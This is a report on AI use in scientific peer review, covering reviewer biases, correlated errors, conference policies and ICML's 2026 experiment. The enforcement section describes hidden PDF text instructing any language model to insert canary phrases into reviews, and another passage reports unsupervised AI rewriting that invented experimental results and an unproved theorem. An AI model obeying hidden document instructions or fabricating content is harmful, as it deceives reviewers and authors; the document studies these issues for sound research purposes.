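The two versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger. Their percentiles for 57 papers had a rank correlation of 0.73, even though the shares of papers they favoured differed by 44 percentage points. A conference could therefore rank papers within each version's scores instead of using a fixed threshold. Each version's top 30% would contain 17 papers, and about 12 would be in both groups. Guo recommends that conferences keep to one version, report which one they use, and check any threshold against human decisions whenever the version changes.

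### Statements about AI use

From its 2027 conference, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on how the authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues tested whether that section affects an AI reviewer's score. They replaced it in the 150 submissions with statements ranging from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI, and left the rest of each paper alone. Each reviewer scored every version it received twice, which made 23,652 reviews in all. The table shows the range of average changes across reviewers and settings, using Jev's most likely rating:

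| What the statement disclosed | Change from "no AI" (0–10 scale) | Significant for |
|---|---|---|
| Help with writing, code or research | −0.07 to +0.13 | No reviewer |
| An AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the text, and the authors checked each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| AI did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 | Every reviewer |

Disclosing ordinary help therefore appears to carry little risk with these reviewers. Disclosing an agent is a bigger concern. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepts the top 27.4% of papers and a single author discloses an agent. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than with a second review alone. The result for Sonnet after a written review could be due to chance.

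The reviewers had just read the experiments, and they lowered the score without checking the code or data. That makes the penalty hard to defend, although experiments that an AI ran may deserve more suspicion. The penalty also rewards authors who understate what the AI did. The simplest remedy, which the researchers suggest, is to collect the statement but not show it to the AI reviewer.

The study used one wording for each level of AI use, and its agent statement was blunter than most real ones. It ran the language models at low reasoning effort and included none from OpenAI. It also didn't test human reviewers, who may be just as biased.

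### Author identity and figures

Alharbi tested whether author details affected how two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Some versions had no author details, and others named highly ranked institutions or invented, obscure ones. Qwen's average score was 7.43 without details, 7.44 with the prestigious names and 7.38 with the obscure ones. Pixtral's scores were just as stable, and the names didn't affect how many planted errors the models found.

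This is only weak reassurance, because these models gave nearly every paper a similar score. Their averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for all groups of papers, while human averages ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. If a model's scores hardly vary with a paper's quality, they may not vary with who wrote it either. Two other studies that Leysen and colleagues cite did find higher AI scores for papers from prestigious institutions, so the effect probably depends on the model.

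Adding figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2, yet the models found fewer of the 145 errors that Alharbi had planted. Overall, they found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when prompted to check the paper's claims against its tables and figures. When they received only the text, they were supposed to mark figures as "not assessable", but half of these reviews described figures that the models had not received. Both models are well behind the current best. In Hamroun's test of four newer models on journal articles, the share of planted flaws found was higher but still ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

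Smaller features of a paper may also affect its score. Across the four models that Qin and colleagues compared, AI scores relative to human scores tended to be lower for papers with many formulas and higher for papers with long titles. These are associations, and neither feature is necessarily the cause. Guo tested one feature directly by deleting the limitations statements from 21 papers. The scores barely changed, which suggests that authors lose little by disclosing their work's weaknesses. Cosmetic rewriting of the whole paper, however, can raise AI scores.

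## What is lost when a few models write many of the reviews?

Conferences and journals send each paper to several reviewers because one often notices what another has missed. But if three reviewers tend to overlook the same flaws, the second and third reports add little to the first, however good each one is.

### The chance that everyone misses a flaw

Suppose that each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a certain serious flaw. If three reviewers judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

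0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 6%

Now suppose that the three mostly agree. In 80% of cases they all react alike, so either they all find the flaw or they all miss it. In the other 20% they judge independently. The chance that nobody finds the flaw is then:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.064 = 0.333, or about 33%

Among 1,000 papers with one such flaw each, the independent reviewers would let 64 through and the like-minded ones 333. Better reviewers only partly make up for this difference. If each like-minded reviewer missed just 20% of flaws, 16% would still get past all three. Each would have to miss only 8% to match three independent reviewers who each miss 40%.

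Shared errors also make false criticisms more convincing. An area chair who reads the same mistaken objection in three reviews will probably treat it as confirmed.

Human reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two AI models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their average error rates predict, even if neither depends on the other. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the flaws 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. Each still misses 40% on average, but three reviewers working independently would all miss 17% of the flaws, not the 6% that multiplying the averages gives. High agreement among AI reviewers therefore means little without a comparison to agreement among people on the same papers.

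Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theory that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still produce worse results overall than noisy, independent evaluators.

### Two measures of similarity

Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviews are more alike than human ones. They compared the reviews' embeddings by cosine similarity, written "sim" below.

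Their first measure, IntraSim, is the average similarity between reviews of the same paper. For a paper *p* with *m* reviews:

IntraSim(*p*) = 2 ÷ [*m* × (*m* − 1)] × the sum of sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) over all pairs of its reviews

For a paper with four reviews, IntraSim is the average similarity across the six pairs of reviews. A high value means the authors are reading much the same text several times.

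InterSim compares reviews of two different papers, *p* and *q*:

InterSim(*p*, *q*) = the average of sim(*r*, *r*′) over every review *r* of *p* and every review *r*′ of *q*

A high InterSim suggests that a reviewer writes similar things whatever the paper is about. (The published formula for InterSim divides only by the number of reviews of *p*, but the reported values fit an average over all pairs.)

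For real reviews, the team used all 75,800 from ICLR 2026, labeled by Pangram's detector. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. This is a small gap of 0.29 standard deviations. If both sets of similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

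Part of the gap comes from length, since the AI reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. Among reviews of similar length, the gap shrank to 0.14 standard deviations. It grew slightly, to 0.35, when the team kept only the weaknesses and questions, so formulaic summaries don't explain it. The "other" group also includes reviews that people wrote with AI help, which may make the gap look smaller than it is.

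The effect was much larger in a simulation with 60 of the papers, which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed using the same prompt:

| Comparison | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, whole review | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The second row is the most informative because it excludes the summaries, which will be similar in any two reviews of the same paper. Without them, the human reviews diverge far more than the AI reviews do. The number of reviews in the simulation implies that each same-paper figure compares one GPT-5.1 review with one Claude review, so the figures don't just reflect similarity between reviews from the same model. But both models followed the same instructions and detailed format, which would make any two reviewers sound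 more alike.

The simulated reviews also reused stock questions. Claude's reviews of 13 of the 60 papers contained "how does the method handle", and GPT-5.1's reviews of eight papers contained "if not, can you comment on". Real ICLR reviews show little of this repetition. In a sample of 2,000 fully AI-generated ones, the most common phrase, "this paper addresses the problem of", appeared in 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for the most common phrase in the other reviews. Reviewers presumably use many different models and prompts, which would reduce repetition. Repeated phrases are also weak evidence of generic criticism, because a stock opening can lead into a specific question.

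### Shared judgement or shared style?

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can't separate the two. Their result for real reviews also comes from comparing reviews of different papers, so it doesn't show whether reviewers of the same paper repeat each other.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) addressed both problems by counting shared criticisms. The model GPT-6 Luna listed the separate criticisms in each review, then grouped those from different reviews of the same paper if a single fix or reply would answer them. The overlap between two reviews is the number of criticisms they share, divided by the number in the review with fewer. If one review makes five criticisms, another makes eight and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

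At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper was 9.1% in 2025, 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. Only the 2026 and 2027 figures are directly comparable, because the 2025 reviews date from after the discussion with authors. Reviews raised about as many problems in 2027 (7.3 each) as in 2026 (7.2), but the number of new problems a third review added to the first two fell from 6.1 to 5.5. Even in 2027, about three quarters of the problems in a third review were not in the first two.

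To see whether AI use was involved, Gusev ran a detector called MELD and compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. The gap was similar, at 5.4 points, in pooled results from five groups of journals in medicine, biology, physics and geoscience.

Shared style explains only a little of this overlap. The measured overlap between pairs of older human reviews rose by 0.5 points when Luna polished them, and by 0.9 points when it rewrote them from an outline of their arguments. MELD also does not simply pick out reviewers who make common criticisms, because among ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, those with high MELD scores overlapped no more than the rest.

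Embedding similarity was a poor measure of repeated criticism. By that measure, reviews of the same paper were already becoming more similar before ChatGPT. Between 2026 and 2027, the overlap in problems nearly doubled, but embedding similarity hardly changed.

AI-written text doesn't account for the whole increase, because overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take their points from a model and reword them, which no text detector could catch. A change to the review form may also have contributed. In 2027 ICLR renamed its "weaknesses" field "critical weaknesses", which could lead reviewers to focus on the same major problems. That would affect the yearly trend but not the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper.

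No person has checked Luna's grouping of the problems, though three other models produced the same pattern. This is still better evidence of shared judgement than text similarity is. The loss is real and seems to be growing, but it is much smaller than the simulation suggests.

### Writing for the model

When authors know which model will review their papers, they have a reason to write for it. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 papers with no new experiments and no human supervision. On average, the new versions scored 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Scores rose with all three reviewer models tested, although the two GPT models tended to raise theirs more than Claude did.

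Most of the changes were in tone and framing. In five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point, the team also found invented material, including made-up experimental results in one and a new theorem without a proof in another. An AI reviewer that gives such a paper a higher score is rewarding invented content, which is a more basic failure than poor taste.

A gain of 0.45 points is about as large as the variation that many models show when they review an unchanged paper again, so it would rarely get a weak submission accepted, but it matters near the acceptance threshold. Because a conference accepts a limited number of papers, the advantage would disappear if all authors rewrote their papers. Authors could still end up rewriting, because anyone who didn't would be at a disadvantage.

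This would make scientific writing less varied, which would be a loss for everyone. The average similarity of the 60 papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 before the rewriting to 0.529 after it, a shift of about one standard deviation. Baumann and colleagues argue that scientific writing would converge on whatever style the AI reviewer favours, which would disadvantage unconventional work.

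Authors have always written to please reviewers, and clear prose helps with most of them. But authors don't know who will review their paper, and specialists disagree about what makes a paper good. If a conference relies on one model, authors can test their drafts on it before they submit.

The incentive may affect what research authors choose to do as well as how they write. Gusev found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. Requests for a wider range of experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and demands for more statistical rigour from 2% to 7%. Authors who notice this shift will presumably put more effort into extra experiments than into explaining their ideas.

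The journal editor writing in Times Higher Education fears that AI-assisted reviews will favour ordinary, uncontroversial research. The editor had expected one reviewer to be an expert on the paper's theory, but nearly all the reviewer's comments were about methods. If a model wrote them, the journal did not get the knowledge it had recruited the reviewer for. This is one editor's experience with one paper, and nobody has yet shown that AI reviewing changes what researchers choose to study.

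### When AI reviews become training data

ICLR publishes its reviews, and developers use them to train specialised AI reviewers. As models write more of these reviews, new AI reviewers will learn partly from the output of older ones. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the new reviewers' judgement.

They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained it on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023. This first reviewer then wrote reviews of ICLR 2024 papers. Next, the team made four copies of the reviewer and trained each on the same number of 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were generated. Each copy then reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which had appeared in the training data, three times.

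The table shows how often each copy gave a paper a 6 and two measures of variety. Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between reviews of the same paper. Spread is how far the reviews of different papers lie from their average.

| Generated reviews in training | Papers rated 6 | Distance, same paper | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.4% | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 43.3% | 0.153 | 0.584 |
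| 66% | about 40% | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Between the first row and the last, distance fell by 11% and spread fell by 5%. The change in distance looks smaller when expressed as similarity, which rose from 0.841 to 0.858. The ratings changed more noticeably, with the share of papers given a low score of 3 falling from 20.1% to 11.2%. When a human reviewer had given a 3, the model trained only on official reviews gave a 5 or 6 in 54.7% of cases, and the model trained only on generated reviews did so in 68.5%.

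In one example, for a paper on generating video, the model trained on official reviews generated requests for comparisons with newer methods and for a discussion of limitations, while the model trained on generated reviews mostly repeated that the novelty was limited and the results weren't convincing.

Ho and colleagues then added another round of training. They compared models whose predecessor had learned from a mix with 33% generated reviews to models whose predecessor had seen only official ones. When the new round included generated reviews, the first group lost more variety, and its same-paper distance was 3% to 8% lower. When the new round used only official reviews, the difference almost vanished, so the loss was largely reversible, at least after one step.

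As a remedy, the team tried adjusting the model while it writes instead of retraining it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. For each of 500 papers, the team recorded these numbers for an official review and for one by the model trained only on generated reviews. They then averaged the differences between the two. Adding a fraction of that average to the model's numbers as it writes pushes its reviews towards the official ones.

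This technique, called activation steering, recovered only about a fifth of the lost spread across papers. The share of ratings that matched at least one official reviewer's rose slightly, from 72.5% to 73.4%, compared with 74.6% for the model that had learned only from official reviews. But reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.142 to 0.132, which is worse for authors waiting for several different opinions.

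Developers should keep human-written reviews in the training data for models that review papers. This is getting harder because newer official reviews increasingly contain AI-generated text. Developers could rely on reviews from before 2023, but those don't cover newer methods or standards.

The experiment used one small model from 2024 and only two rounds of training, whereas leading developers train on far more than conference reviews. Its measures of variety are also based on embeddings, so some of the loss may be in style. The experiment shows that the loop can narrow judgement, but it does not measure how fast this is happening to the models reviewers use now.

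### Two conditions for automation

Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They argue that any system that does must preserve the variety of expert opinion that peer review brings together, and must make it hard for authors to raise their scores without improving the science. They don't consider these conditions sufficient, because a community would still have to decide who is accountable for mistakes and how much oversight to give up for speed.

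One of the four objections they answer is that human reviewers are inconsistent and biased, so AI could hardly be worse. They reply that human errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out when an area chair combines several reviews, while errors that come from shared training don't. This is the point of the calculation above, and it is their best argument. But human reviewers also share biases, for instance towards fashionable topics, and a model that makes far fewer errors could still be more reliable than a group of them.

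Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but authors remain responsible for everything in their papers, and unsupervised rewriting puts invented claims under their names. The team didn't ask people to compare the versions, so some of the higher scores may reflect clearer writing.

They argue that the prospect of better models solving these problems doesn't justify using systems that fail now, and that authors may not have equal access to the best models. But newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so both tests need repeating on current systems.

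The last objection is that bans on AI can't be enforced. They answer that they aren't asking for a complete ban. People may use AI for help, but it shouldn't make judgements that affect acceptance until researchers have tested it properly.

Under one proposal, a venue would test an AI reviewer's resistance to manipulation, show that it raises few false alarms, and publish the model version and prompts before using it. But publishing the prompts can make manipulation easier, because authors can tailor their papers to them. AAAI withheld its prompts for this reason.

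The condition on variety needs a more precise definition. When two reviewers report the same fatal flaw, their reviews are less varied, but their agreement is useful to an area chair. Counting distinct, valid criticisms would be a better test than measuring how similar the texts are.

### Do different models or roles restore variety?

Using models from several companies may not make a conference's AI reviews much more independent. In the study of *Nature*-family papers by Seungone Kim and colleagues, models from three companies repeated each other's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did.

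*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency outside peer review. The study compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so 33% is probably too low a baseline. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones may be common to all of them.

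Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests this may be because the companies train similar kinds of model on much of the same internet text, with similar human feedback. Verma writes that human feedback also gives models values that reviewers didn't choose. The OpenAI models in his study strongly emphasized benevolence and tolerance, which are good qualities in an assistant but may make a reviewer too lenient.

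Giving a model different reviewer roles changes its reviews but doesn't clearly make them more independent. *PeerCheck* (2026) had three older models review papers as a professor, a PhD student, an undergraduate or an industry expert. The roles shifted the scores and vocabulary, but differently for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its highest score, an 8, to 57.7% of papers as a PhD student and 53.5% as a professor. Both roles draw on the same model, whereas a real professor has read and done things that a student hasn't. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) similarly found that telling a model to act as an expert made its criticism more systematic but not consistently more like a human reviewer's.

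Giving each review different information looks more promising. Goyal and colleagues measured how much repeated reviews of a paper varied. Human committees scored 0.43, ScholarPeer 0.31, and the other AI systems 0.25 at most. The researchers suggest that ScholarPeer's reviews vary more than those of other AI systems because its literature searches and questions differ each time. Specialised models trained on reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02. But Ho and colleagues, using a different measure, found that such models gave more varied reviews than general-purpose ones, so these rankings depend heavily on the measure and settings.

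Mixing people and models keeps more variety than any of these methods. In Seungone Kim's simulated panels, replacing one of three human reviewers with a model lost almost no distinct, useful criticism. That result assumes that the other two reviewers wrote their own reviews. At ICLR 2027, however, MELD flagged both reviews in 40% of pairs, up from 4% in 2025. Some of those reviewers will have used AI only to polish their prose, but when a conference adds an official AI review, it may often be the paper's third AI review.

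## Can conferences control how reviewers use AI?

Conferences can influence how reviewers use AI, but can't reliably check it. In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a ban reduced the use of language models without ending it. The organisers caught a small share of offenders by hiding instructions in the papers. Commercial detectors would catch more, but would also flag some reviewers who had followed the rules.

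### The rules in 2026 and 2027

As background to the ICML experiment, Kim and colleagues compared the rules at computer science conferences and a few general science journals. All of these venues expect reviewers to form their own judgement, take responsibility for their reviews and keep papers away from tools that might leak them. Otherwise the rules differ widely:

| Venue | What reviewers may use a language model for |
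|---|---|
| CVPR 2026 (computer vision) | Nothing |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing under one rule; understanding papers and polishing text under the other |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Only the conference's own model, and only on certain papers |
| AAAI | Improving the wording, without giving the model any of the paper |
| *Nature* journals | Improving the wording, without giving the paper to public or unsecured tools |
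| ACL Rolling Review | Polishing, and some help with understanding, such as checking proofs |
| ICLR 2027 | Limited help with writing, if reviewers disclose it and hand in their original text |
| QIP 2027 (quantum information) | Assistance, if reviewers disclose it and assess the paper themselves |

ICLR has changed its approach the most. For 2026, it required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and held them responsible for the result. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* adds that anyone who generates or edits part of a review with a model must submit their prompts and the assessment they wrote themselves. Senior area chairs and programme chairs can compare this assessment with the review, and a substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation. Authors never see the original assessment. The policy also suggests that reviewers skip the model and submit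 their own text. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* relies on disclosure too and requires reviewers to verify any AI analysis they depend on.

Even people who study these rules interpret them differently, and reviewers with several papers to read and a deadline are unlikely to be more consistent. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists ICLR 2026 among the conferences that allowed AI only for polishing reviews. Kim and colleagues put it among those that didn't explicitly prohibit any particular kind of AI help.

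Confidentiality is one reason for the restrictions. AAAI warns reviewers that a language model may disclose part of a prompt to other users. ICML's permissive rule allowed reviewers to upload papers only to services that don't train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it. NeurIPS (2026) explains that authors trust that their submissions won't leak beyond the people responsible for their review. It adds that the field is still learning where models improve reviewing and where they worsen it.

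Organisers also want reviewers to make the judgements themselves. Under its permissive rule, ICML let reviewers ask a model to explain a concept or find related work, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. It recommended that reviewers write their assessment outside the model and return to the model only to polish the text.

Journals began with fewer rules. *AI in peer review*, a research scan by Kyle Dase and colleagues, reports that in early 2024 only two of the ten largest commercial publishers, Elsevier and Taylor & Francis, had a specific rule on reviewers' use of AI. Both banned it over confidentiality and copyright. Most publishers now bar reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools. Saha and colleagues list Taylor & Francis among the venues that let reviewers use AI for polishing, so its rule has apparently loosened.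 Journals in the humanities and social sciences remain less likely to have any rule.

AAAI strictly limits how its human reviewers use AI, but for its 2027 conference it is again giving each main-track paper one official AI review alongside the human ones. Reviewers can see it only after submitting their own, which should protect their independence at that stage. Models also summarise the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members, but people make all the decisions.

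Support for official AI reviews depends on how the question is asked. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support them. In a survey after ICML 2026, 53.9% of 1,457 respondents supported a pilot and 29.9% opposed one. But most of the supporters wanted the reviews to be optional for authors, and only 22.2% of all respondents wanted them for every paper.

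### How ICML tested its two rules

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it offered a ban and a permissive rule, and asked people which they preferred. For 29% of main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban. Half of the reviewers were willing to work under either rule, so Kim and colleagues could assign some rules at random.

They first randomised papers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive rule, they moved 1,686 to the ban and left the rest:

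| Outcome | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, was statistically significant.

They also randomised reviewers who had no preference, assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. Both groups had at least one reviewer on each of 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, and reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% longer.

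Area chairs rated the reviews of papers under the permissive rule slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared when the team adjusted for review length. An earlier NeurIPS experiment found that people rated reviews more highly when researchers padded them with useless text, so the higher ratings may not reflect better advice. When the team compared the two groups of reviewers on the same papers, the ratings didn't differ.

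### Why the experiment doesn't measure the effect of AI

ICML randomised its rules on AI use, and many reviewers didn't follow them. In the anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model. Of those under the permissive rule, 91.5% said they had used one and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The most common forbidden uses were brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). The rule didn't mention checking technical correctness, which 40.7% had used a model to do.

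Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of reviews by those assigned to the permissive rule. By that measure, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only about 13 percentage points.

Such a small change could hide a sizeable effect. Suppose that using a model raises a reviewer's score by half a point. If the ban prevents this in 13% of reviews, the average difference between the groups is:

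0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071, so the experiment couldn't rule out an effect of that size. The self-reports suggest a much larger gap in use, of 69 percentage points. If that figure is closer to the truth, the experiment rules out average effects above roughly 0.1 points. But the survey groups included people who had chosen their rule, so the gap between randomly assigned reviewers may have been smaller.

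Kim and colleagues point out that disobedience alone can't explain the near-zero results, because the ban did change behaviour. The permissive rule allowed help with reading and polishing but prohibited the uses most likely to affect a verdict, so the experiment can't show what would happen if models supplied the criticisms. It suggests organisers can choose between these two rules for other reasons, such as confidentiality, without much effect on which papers they accept.

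The survey has weaknesses. The 1,311 reviewers who responded were about 7% of the total, and the organisers excluded anyone they had caught breaking the ban. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this hardly changed the rates of rule-breaking. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they didn't know where the limits were.

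### How ICML caught rule-breakers

ICML enforced the ban by hiding instructions in the papers' PDFs rather than using an ordinary AI detector. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the conference's organisers, describes the method. The organisers built a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added text to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that instructed any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the review usually contained both phrases. In trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

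The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer is very unlikely to write both by accident. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, or 1.5% of reviews under the ban. ICML deleted those reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, so ICML deleted the rest of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

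Authors received the heaviest penalty. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, usually called a reciprocal reviewer, and warns that reviewers who fail in their duties may have all their own papers rejected. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions. Their co-authors lost those papers too, even if they knew nothing about the reviews. The reviewers had less excuse, because ICML had assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

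The organisers acknowledge that their method is easy to evade and may catch only the most careless cases. The 506 people were about one in 20 reviewers under the ban, while more than one in five survey respondents under it admitted to using a model. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because a chatbot given only the reviewer's own draft never receives the hidden instruction. Reviewers and developers can also adapt, and some survey respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete".

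ICML enforced part of its two-rule system with very little risk to innocent reviewers, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling the system impossible to enforce. But the test ICML used can't enforce the permissive rule, because reviewers under that rule could legitimately upload the paper. The test flagged 2.9% of their reviews, and ICML took no action.

### How many innocent reviewers would a detector accuse?

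A rule that allows polishing but bans AI-written criticism requires organisers to tell the two apart. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They began with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, then had models polish them, expand their main points into full reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labelled a review "AI", using newer models and more varied prompts for the last three rows:

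| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Written by a person, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by a model from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by a model with a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The three free detectors did worse. The best, Fast-DetectGPT, found only about 70% of the fully AI-generated reviews and still flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

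An error rate of 3.1% sounds low, but conferences have a lot of reviews. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for that year's conference. Suppose that reviewers wrote 30,000 of those themselves and used a model only to polish them, as a polishing rule allows. The number of wrongful accusations would be:

30,000 × 0.031 = 930

Saha and colleagues get a higher figure, 2,250, by applying a 3% error rate to about 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025. That figure would be right only if every reviewer had polished their own text. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the example above would produce 30 wrongful accusations of misconduct.

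The risk to an individual is larger than 3.1%, because each ICLR reviewer wrote about four reviews. If someone polishes all four and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.969⁴ = 0.118, or about 12%

Under a penalty like ICML's, one such flag could lead to the rejection of every paper the reviewer had submitted. The risk also depends on which model the reviewer uses. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished with GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished with Alibaba's Qwen3.

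A complete ban is easier to enforce fairly, because Pangram hardly ever flags text that a person wrote unaided. Its developer reports about one error in 10,000, which would mean roughly eight wrongful accusations at ICLR even if every review were written without AI. But Pangram classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so most polishing would go unnoticed. Organisers who are mainly worried about AI-written criticism may accept this.

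Reviewers can try to disguise AI text with "humaniser" programs that paraphrase it. Pangram still labelled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews as AI or mixed. GPTZero, however, labelled 3.0% of polished reviews as AI before a humaniser rewrote them and 65.6% afterwards. A reviewer who had only polished a review and then used a humaniser as a precaution could therefore be much more likely to be falsely accused.

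Better detectors won't necessarily solve the problem. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector published in October, reports no false positives on the human reviews in the same benchmark and nearly perfect detection of AI-generated ones. But the detector often labelled human reviews as AI-generated when a model had polished them. Its developers say the correct label for such text is inherently subjective because it depends on how much the model changed the writing.

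Polishing can also change what a review says. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new criticisms when asked only to improve the writing, so a reviewer who meant to follow the rules could submit objections they never had. This happened more often if the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit or lacked an instruction to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished this way as AI.

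ICLR's requirement for the original text should help, because organisers can check whether a criticism was already there instead of guessing from the style. A dishonest reviewer could still have a model write the "original". ICLR forbids this, but to prove it, organisers would again have to detect AI-written text.

### Who answers for a review that a model wrote?

In principle, conferences can control how reviewers use AI, since ICML, ICLR and AAAI all hold reviewers responsible for everything they submit. ICLR can act on a bad review without proving whether a person or an AI wrote it. In its response to AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR (2025) warned that reviewers who post very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It uses detectors only to decide which reviews need a closer look.

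This works best when someone can check the mistake. An area chair can confirm in a minute that a reference doesn't exist. But if a reviewer adopts a model's mistaken view that a paper lacks novelty, the review may contain no false statement to point to, and human reviewers make the same misjudgement. Authors don't know who their reviewers are, so they can complain about a review but can't ask its writer to defend it in public. *AI's Latest Casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to the person who made it. Tracing judgements was already difficult for authors before language models, but organisers could assume that the person who signed a review had formed its opinions.

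Of the ICML reviewers who had used a model, 17.4% said that they would hesitate to stand behind at least a few of the substantive claims in their reviews, while the other 82.6% would stand behind all of them. The survey has no comparable figure for non-users, so AI may not be the reason for the hesitation. About 11% of users felt less ownership of their reviews than they would have without a model, while 20% felt more. Research on other kinds of writing has found an "AI ghostwriter" effect, in which people don't feel that they wrote an AI-generated text but still put only their own names on it.

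An official AI review has no individual reviewer to penalise. AAAI limits the harm by labelling the review and giving it no formal role in the decision. But authors who waste a week on one of its mistaken suggestions can hold only the conference accountable.

### Over-reliance and the loss of reviewing skill

People rely on AI too much when they accept its mistakes or stop thinking for themselves. Kim and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which using AI biased people's judgement, led them to accept wrong answers or gave them fewer chances to build expertise. They also cite studies in which AI improved decisions or helped people learn. The results vary with the task and the tool, and they say that neither the risks nor the benefits are well understood in peer review.

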